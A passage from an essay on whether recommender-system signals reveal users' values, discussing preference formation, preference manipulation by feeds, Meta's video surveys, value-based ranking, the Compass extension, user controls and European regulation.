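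Fedorova and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain when such campaigns can work. A recommender with limited data learns only the strongest patterns in people's ratings, so it may miss a minority's tastes and offer everyone popular items. If enough people in the majority rate a niche item higher than they think it deserves, they can make the minority's pattern strong enough for the system to detect. But if they exaggerate too much, the system will classify them as members of the minority and give them worse recommendations. In a simulation using records from the book site Goodreads, the researchers altered the records of 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books, to mimic a campaign for ten niche books. Recommendations for readers who preferred niche books improved significantly, with little effect on overall accuracy. In the model, the platform can benefit too, because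 its recommendations improve and campaigners engage more.

A campaigner's clicks may express a concern for fairness more clearly than ordinary reading would, but an engineer could easily be wrong to take them as a sign that the campaigner enjoys the book. Similarly, watching a famine report out of duty can express a value without showing enjoyment.

### Preferences that form in answering

Even a user with no strategy, looking at a full range of options, may have no settled preference to reveal. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form their preferences when they have to choose or answer, so the form of the question can affect the result. For example, many people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, but ask a higher price to sell the second gamble. Asking for a price seems to make them think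 more about the size of the prize.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite evidence that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the odds are the same. They conclude that asking about a preference itself influences how it forms.

This problem affects surveys as much as clicks, since much of the evidence for it comes from people's answers to questions. A platform therefore cannot solve it just by replacing its logs with a questionnaire. But a researcher can ask the same thing in several ways and distrust answers that change with the wording, and the answers usually have no effect on what participants see. On a feed, a person responds to thousands of items, and each response helps determine what appears next. Someone who watches a boxing clip on Monday because everything else on offer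 looked duller may have a feed full of boxing by Friday and, after a month, a real interest in it.

Slovic's thesis is most damaging to the view that a choice reveals a preference the person already had. A behaviourist like Johanna Thoma can still treat preferences as patterns of choice, but has to accept that a pattern may hold only within a particular feed. On the endorsement view, it does not matter if someone first forms a preference when a researcher asks, provided they form it by thinking about the thing itself and not because of the question's wording. Richard Moran's account of avowal even implies that people will make up their minds when they answer.

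On the conduct view, lasting concerns largely avoid the objection that recommenders create the preferences they infer. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Someone who has spent years looking for herons in bad weather does not form a new interest in birds each time a recommender shows them a video.

### Judging a change before or after it happens

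If feeds inevitably influence what people want, we need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable. Carroll and colleagues' comparison with a random feed is one attempt. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people sometimes welcome a change that a random feed would never have produced. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a feed of mushroom recipes that brought this about would benefit that researcher.

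Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders respect people's preferences about their own preferences and how these change. Someone who wants to like jazz may be happy to learn about it from a good documentary but object if a platform adds it to every playlist without telling them. Ideally, the system would predict how an item might change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

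Asking permission would work best for large, foreseeable changes. A single video usually has a tiny effect, so a user could reasonably agree to each of a thousand videos but object to their combined result. People also often have no view about a change they have never imagined. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might first alter what people want to want, and then change their preferences with their permission. They think these higher-level preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but do not know how hard they would be to shift.

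Kanwal and Tran require that people, judging by the preferences they have at the end of the process, still support how events unfolded. This standard allows for good changes that nobody would have requested. But if it were the only requirement, a system could meet it by changing people's preferences so that they approve of what happened.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the danger with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Bob rates each showing at −100 before he changes and at +100 afterwards. If doing nothing counts as 0, three showings would have these totals:

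| Whose judgement counts | Total for three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each showing | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 |

Judging by Bob's final preferences would justify even a single showing. But relying on people's original preferences also causes problems. A therapy chatbot that kept to the original preferences of someone attached to unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns, even if the person would later have questioned them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight standards and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer this to its doing nothing, so in Bob's case the system would never act.

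### Someone who approves of what the feed made of them

Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the same numbers could describe a change that seems desirable. Suppose the Welsh speaker used to find choirs tedious and would have refused any attempt to interest her in them. Her feed keeps showing them anyway, and a year later she sings every week and is delighted. Both changes fail if the test is permission in advance and pass if it is later approval, yet most of us would judge them differently.

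Kanwal and Tran can distinguish Bob's case from the singer's because they add other limits. One is that a system should not make people's beliefs less accurate when their preferences depend on those beliefs. Bob approves of his new interests because he now believes false things, whereas the singer's enjoyment does not depend on a mistake. Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences, compared with some baseline, but they do not specify the baseline.

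A harder case, involving no false beliefs, would be a man who used to read novels in the evenings and now watches short clips. The change took three years, and he understands how the feed caused it. He loves the clips, thinks they are a good use of his time, and doesn't miss the novels, though his former self would have been appalled.

On all four views, his viewing could now express a value. He chooses clips when he could read, endorses the choice, can explain its place in his life, and, we can suppose, makes an effort to find good ones. Harry Frankfurt would accept this even if the feed had also produced his approval. It would be odd to tell him that his real values are those of a former self he no longer resembles. He has also experienced both ways of life, which his former self had not.

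But his approval may be weak evidence that the change was good for him, depending on whether he would have disapproved of a bad one. If 90 per cent of people approve after a good change and 90 per cent after a bad one, his approval is no evidence either way. If only 30 per cent approve after a bad one, his approval triples the odds that the change was good. A platform could learn something about this by randomly steering some willing users towards clips and others towards long documentaries. If both groups ended up equally pleased with how they had changed, we could not use their approval to judge which change was better. Asking the man again after a month away from the app might not help much, since the effects that Gauthier and colleagues found did not disappear when people switched the algorithm off.

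Even a good result would not show that the platform had acted acceptably. An adult may love the piano because her parents forced her to practise, and still think they were cruel. Her playing expresses a love of music that is her own. Similarly, the man's viewing may express what he now values, even if the platform should not have changed him as it did.

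## What each view asks of recommender design

An engineer who wants a recommender to serve people's values has to decide which signals to trust, what to ask users and how to recognise a mistake. The four views lead to different decisions:

| View | What can count as evidence | What the platform must ask | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice reveals preference | Searches, follows, purchases, and clicks on one of several items that the user noticed and understood | Nothing about values, but sometimes what the user took an item to be | The user would have picked another available item |
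| Values are what a person endorses | Calm judgements, and limits, blocks and other attempts to control one's own use | Whether an item was worth the time, and whether the user wants to want such things | The feed keeps serving a desire that the user rejects |
| Values are what a person can claim as their own | Behaviour under a description that the user accepts | What the user was doing, before suggesting an answer | An item arrives for a reason that the user would not recognise |
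| Conduct shows what a person values | Patterns over months, especially when acting took effort | Facts that help to interpret the pattern, such as the date of an exam | The system mistakes convenience for care, or drops a real concern because the user disowns it |

Researchers and companies have tried several ways of going beyond engagement, and none of them follows a single view all the way through.

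### Surveys about single videos

Platforms have a commercial reason to rank by engagement. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently keep using a platform for longer, and spend more time on it, than people with chronological feeds. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the alternatives in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which grew out of a workshop for people from industry and universities. They found that platforms could retain even more users by adding estimates of an item's quality and answers to surveys about particular items, but they also found that changes to ranking seldom affected wellbeing or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect.

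In Tech Policy Press' podcast about the review, *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a speaker who had worked at Facebook said that many other companies had found the same things. Pinterest worked with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute on a field guide to non-engagement signals. The guide covers emotional wellbeing, the use of generative AI to judge quality, and retention, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*.

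No platform can ask every user about every video, so engineers train a model on a sample of answers and use it to predict the rest. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe doing this at Meta. In December 2024 and January 2025, users in 18 countries answered one of three questions just after a video appeared in their feed. The researchers then tested whether each answer helped predict if the user would come back the next day. Without survey answers, their model was right 78.0 per cent of the time.

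| Question | Answers | Correct predictions with the answer added |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| How well does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |

On the endorsement view, the second question is the best of the three because it asks for a judgement of worth much like the one Gary Watson has in mind. But it did not improve the forecast, and Bakhshi and colleagues reasonably chose the first question because they wanted to predict whether people would return. Someone who hates how much they scroll could truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. A company that always chooses questions for their predictive power may drop the ones that come closest to asking what people value.

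Meta's engineers used the answers to train a model that estimates how any user would answer about any video. The ranking formula adds points when the estimated chance of a positive answer is above 76 per cent and subtracts points when it is below 38 per cent. In a 14-day live test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 per cent and other negative feedback by about 1.5 per cent, while the number of sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent. The drop in negative feedback is better evidence of benefit than the rise in sessions. The researchers acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-term value to users. For most users on most videos, the "answer" in the formula is still a prediction from logged behaviour.

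### Whether people come back

Return visits may be better evidence of benefit than anything a user does during a session, because people usually decide more deliberately when they open an app than when they watch one more clip. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people stay away altogether once visits do them more harm than good. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a visit rate that rises and falls.

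Each past visit raises the rate in two ways. Moreish items create a pull that fades quickly, and useful items create one that fades slowly. If s is the time since a past visit, then:

Visit rate = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past sessions. α₁ is the average number of further visits that a session directly triggers by being moreish, and α₂ is the average number it directly triggers by being useful. β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which these two effects fade, and β₁ is larger by assumption.

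The table compares two invented sessions. It uses the fading speeds from the researchers' simulations, 4 and 1, and measures time in days.

| | Moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Useful session (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the daily visit rate immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| After half a day | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| After one day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| After two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Extra visits directly triggered in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

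An engineer who only counted return visits would rate the two sessions equally. But 30 per cent of the visits triggered by the useful session come more than a day later, compared with 9 per cent for the moreish one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, engineers with enough data could use the timing of visits to estimate both effects for each user. They could then rank items by usefulness alone. In simulations with users who behaved as the model assumes, this served them much better than ranking by engagement.

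The method would be harder to apply to real users. The proof assumes that what people see does not depend on when they visited before, but most feeds change after every visit. Each sample in the simulations contained 1,000 sessions, and someone who opens an app five times a day would take more than six months to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues mention that a platform could pool the records of users who behave alike, but this would again raise Owen King's objection to attributing aims to people because of what similar people want.

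The proof also shows only that engineers can separate a pull that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Attributing the slow one to usefulness requires a further assumption. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habits fade slowly too. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model, so engineers using their method could mistake a lasting compulsion for a lasting benefit.

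Some helpful recommendations also lead people to use a platform less. A video that shows someone how to fix a tap properly may give them no reason to return for years, and a good essay about attention may persuade a reader to delete the app. On the endorsement view, the essay might still be the platform's best recommendation to that reader.

### Ranking by values that users choose

A platform could instead let users say which values they want their feed to express. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a system for X using Schwartz's nineteen values. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results.

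Suppose a user sets tradition to 1, caring to 0.5 and wealth to −1. A post about a village choir that rates 5 for tradition and 2 for caring scores 6 points. A post about an old family firm of watchmakers that rates 4 for tradition and 5 for wealth scores −1, so it appears lower in the feed.

The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model's ratings were 0.95 points from the human average, while a typical person's were 1.07 points from the average of everyone else's. A post that attacks a value gets 0, the same as an unrelated post, so a user who cares about equality can't use the equality slider to push down posts that sneer at equality.

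In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. They then saw pairs of feeds made from posts that X had recommended to them. One feed kept X's order and the other ranked the posts by one of the participant's four most important values. Asked which feed contained more of that value, participants picked the right one in 76.1 per cent of trials, when guessing would have been right half the time. They did better with some values than others:

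| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 39 | 90% |
| Tradition | 17 | 82% |
| Independent thought | 84 | 73% |
| Independent action | 71 | 62% |
| Avoiding upsetting others | 17 | 47% |

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 61.5 per cent of the time. The lower figure is not much better than guessing, and it is the more relevant one because most people have more than one value.

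Recognising a feed is different from preferring it, and participants did not use their new feeds for even a day. For the 47 people who could move all nineteen sliders, the new order barely correlated with X's. A random order would barely correlate with it either, so the low correlation does not by itself support what Doting reads it as a sign of, that engagement does not reflect what users want.

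The sliders also measure something slightly different from values. People's settings correlated with their questionnaire answers at 0.39 on average, so many participants did not simply ask for posts that express what they care about most. A person can, for example, value humility without wanting to read about it. Someone who values tolerance may want to read people they disagree with, and posts praising tolerance would not give them that.

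A feed that users have matched to their own values may stop showing them other people's values. In the Twitter audit, the feed of tweets users wanted similarly contained less from the other political side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can turn a value up or down, or promoting posts that appeal to people with opposing values. Both would partly override what users asked for.

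The choice view gives little support to this method, since moving a slider takes little effort and the user can't easily predict the effect. The method suits the endorsement view better, provided that people set the sliders to reflect what they approve of. It only partly suits the view that people must be able to claim their values as their own, because users choose from a psychologist's list. The Welsh speaker could turn up "tradition", but she might then get military parades and Sunday roasts along with anything in Welsh.

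### Reflection inside the feed

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets users describe, in their own words, a kind of video they want to see more of or avoid. A language model expands the description into a list of relevant topics. While users watch, the extension occasionally asks whether a borderline video fits the description, and revises the list according to their answers. It also suggests new preferences, for example when someone dislikes a gaming clip after watching several. From time to time, it summarises what they have been watching.

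The extension then removes unwanted videos from the feed before they appear. If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the user wants to see more of, it searches for suitable videos in a background tab, plays them and likes some of them, so that YouTube will recommend more like them. If this has little effect, it inserts suitable videos directly into the feed.

The researchers tested Compass with 15 people, who watched Shorts for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used the full version. The other seven had a version with a separate settings page, no prompts in the feed, and a button for steering YouTube's recommendations again.

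| | Compass | Separate settings page |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to preferences per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed that users had asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Sense of control over the feed (average rating) | 5.28 | 4.19 |

Both groups created preferences about as often, but the seven people with the settings page made only one revision between them. One of them forgot that the system existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". Compass users made 92 revisions, 73 of them without leaving the feed. For such a small study, this is good evidence that people will refine what they have asked for if the question comes up while they are watching.

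Compass steered YouTube's recommendations about four times as often as the other version did and inserted 107 videos itself, so the better match may be due more to automation than to reflection. Compass users also rated their time as slightly better spent, the measure closest to endorsement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People mostly asked for topics, such as New York restaurants or the history of the Beatles. They seldom mentioned variety, pace or compulsive use, perhaps because the prompts drew their attention to what was on the screen. These requests still come closer than an engineer's label to the "narrative accuracy" that Greene and Shmueli want. The Welsh speaker could ask in her own words for programmes in Welsh. But Barua and colleagues warn that their matching method may not capture preferences about a video's intent or style, so it might not reflect why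 she wants them.

Compass may also supply the preferences it is meant to discover. Users added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed, where Compass suggests them. Judging by the choice blindness experiments, someone who accepts a suggestion may come to think of it as their own idea. An open question, such as "What would you like more of?", would be safer but take longer to answer.

After ten days of using Compass, a user's YouTube log also contains searches and likes that the user never made, but that follow from something they said they wanted. A researcher who treated these as revealed preferences would unknowingly be studying stated preferences.

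### Controls that people leave alone

Most platforms already have some controls, but Lazar and colleagues note that usually only a small minority of users adopt them. Brown quotes Stray and colleagues' observation that many users don't see the value in using them. He replies that this finding covers only existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of one kind, and not more ambitious ones.

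Brown has in mind conversational recommenders, which people could instruct in ordinary language, and "middleware", which would let users replace a platform's ranking with one from another organisation. For example, a group of universities could offer a feed of sources they considered reliable. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is one attempt to let people control a recommender in natural language.

The Compass study gives Brown some support, because people revised their preferences far more often when they could do so in the feed. But participants received $80 each and knew that researchers were interested in how they used the system. Barua and colleagues provide some evidence against Brown, reporting that only a small fraction of people build a feed on platforms that allow it. Choosing a feed that somebody else built takes less work, so middleware could still succeed. Lazar and colleagues blame its slow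 progress mainly on platforms' refusal to share behavioural data.

Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found that when people use controls, their actions agree well with survey answers and measures of quality. People who don't use them are not necessarily content. An engineer could therefore give a lot of weight to a tap on "not interested" and draw no conclusion from its absence.

Lazar and colleagues go further and propose building recommenders around language models that work from a written statement of a user's goals. The user could inspect and correct the statement, and the system could gather items from across the web. This suits the endorsement view and the view that people must be able to claim their values. It would work badly for someone whose conduct is better than their principles, such as Huckleberry Finn, because a recommender based only on his stated goals would help him turn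 Jim in.

### Explanations and surprises

People can use controls better if they know why they are seeing a recommendation. This is one reason to explain what "users like you" means, as Brown proposes, so that people like Farah do not think a recommendation is based on their behaviour when it is based on their address.

Brown distinguishes two ways of producing explanations. Engineers can build a recommender that people can understand, or add a second program to explain the output of one that people can't. The second approach is easier to apply to existing systems, but its explanations, like people's explanations of their own choices, can be plausible without identifying the cause, as when the shoppers praised the quality of identical stockings. A platform should therefore test its explanations by changing the supposed cause. If it tells Farah that her location explains her feed, changing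 the location should change the feed.

Brown also worries that giving people too much control could stop them from learning about themselves. If Spotify had always asked Ellie House what she wanted to hear, she would probably never have come across the "sapphic" playlist. Brown suggests that platforms keep grouping users by similarity but tell them about it. For instance, a platform could tell a user that they often engage with content popular among LGBTQ+ people and ask if they would like more.

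House would have learned more from such a message than she did from a playlist, but the message could also do harm. It might appear on a television in front of her family. It also suggests an interpretation before the user can form one, and people may accept it too readily. A less intrusive option would be to reserve a small part of the feed for things the user has not asked for, label it as such, and explain the selection only on request. On the conduct view, these items would also help engineers find out what a user responds to.

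### What the law requires

European law gives people some rights over inferred preferences, mostly without mentioning values. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Article 16 lets them correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, including by adding a statement. Brown's user could argue that a record of twelve seconds' viewing is incomplete without a note that a spouse was talking. Article 16 does not specify how much weight a ranking formula must give the note.

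Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to profiling that a company justifies by its own "legitimate interests". If someone objects, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the company relies on consent instead, it needs a clear act of agreement, and under European guidance, scrolling does not count.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily from the place where the ranked items appear. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that does not use profiling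 for each recommender.

These rules help people who want to avoid inferred preferences more than people who want better ones. Meta, for example, publishes descriptions of the signals and prediction models that rank posts in Facebook's Feed. These descriptions are general, so Farah could learn from one that location matters, but not that her own address explains what she sees. A feed without profiling would avoid the mistaken inference about her, but it also wouldn't be tailored to her progressive views.

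The way a platform presents the choice of feed matters too. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram easier access to a feed without profiling, and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled one. A user who has to make the same choice every time they open an app may eventually give up, and an engineer looking at the log could easily mistake this for a preference for the profiled feed.

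Regulators have also begun to address compulsive use. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsion, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. Engineers could count the same behaviour as successful engagement. The finding is not final, and TikTok has a right to respond.

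New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of data associated with the user or their device to select or rank items. Both make exceptions, under certain conditions, for items the user has expressly requested. They therefore treat requests differently from inferences, as someone who holds the endorsement view might. But requests can also be impulsive. A child may ask for one more video from a favourite creator without thinking about it.

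### The costs of asking

Every question takes time and attention. Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 items, which is acceptable in a paid study but too many for someone casually using an app. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment, some participants who could move all nineteen sliders complained of too many options, while others disliked being limited to two or five. Prompts in the feed spread the effort out, but they also interrupt people who opened the app to rest. Compass let users reduce how often it prompted them, which seems a sensible compromise. A platform could also ask only when the answer would change the ranking.

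Platforms may lose engagement as well. In the earlier worked example of a moreish feed, adding breaks raised the user's benefit by half but shortened sessions by an eighth. A company that sells advertising would lose income unless more people came back. The loss need not be large. Meta's survey model slightly increased use, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early evidence that ranking anti-democratic posts lower caused no measurable loss of engagement. But companies that adopt only changes that cost them nothing will not address the most profitable conflicts between engagement and considered preferences.

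Asking people what they value seems less paternalistic than deciding for them, but designers still choose the list of values, the wording of the questions and the settings for people who never answer. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that a platform or a government could use value-based ranking to impose its own values on people. Even an honest designer has to decide whether the preferences someone set on Sunday morning should override what they want to watch on Thursday night. One reasonable approach, suggested by the phone experiment, is to let users decide how binding their own settings are and to delay changes by a day. A nurse who wants silly videos after a night shift could then make an exception for those times in advance.

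Loss of privacy may be the most serious drawback of asking people about their values, because a statement of someone's values can be more revealing than a record of their clicks. A person's settings for tradition, equality and national security would often give a fair idea of how they vote. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A company that asked about or inferred people's values could easily come under this rule.

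Lazar and colleagues argue that language models could reduce surveillance, because a recommender that understands both the items and the user's goals would not need logs from millions of people. They expect capable models to run on people's own devices before long, so users' stated goals could stay there. Current prototypes still share data with outside companies. Compass, for example, sends its language tasks to OpenAI, and its YouTube searches reveal to Google what the user wants to see.

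The four views also differ in how much personal data they require. On the choice view, an engineer could manage with a short record of clear choices. On the two views that rely on people's own judgement, a few well-timed answers might be enough, but those answers would be intimate. On the conduct view, people wouldn't have to answer such questions, but few would agree to the tracking involved just to get better video recommendations, since an engineer would need to follow them for months, through several apps and preferably offline, to distinguish what they care about from what is convenient.
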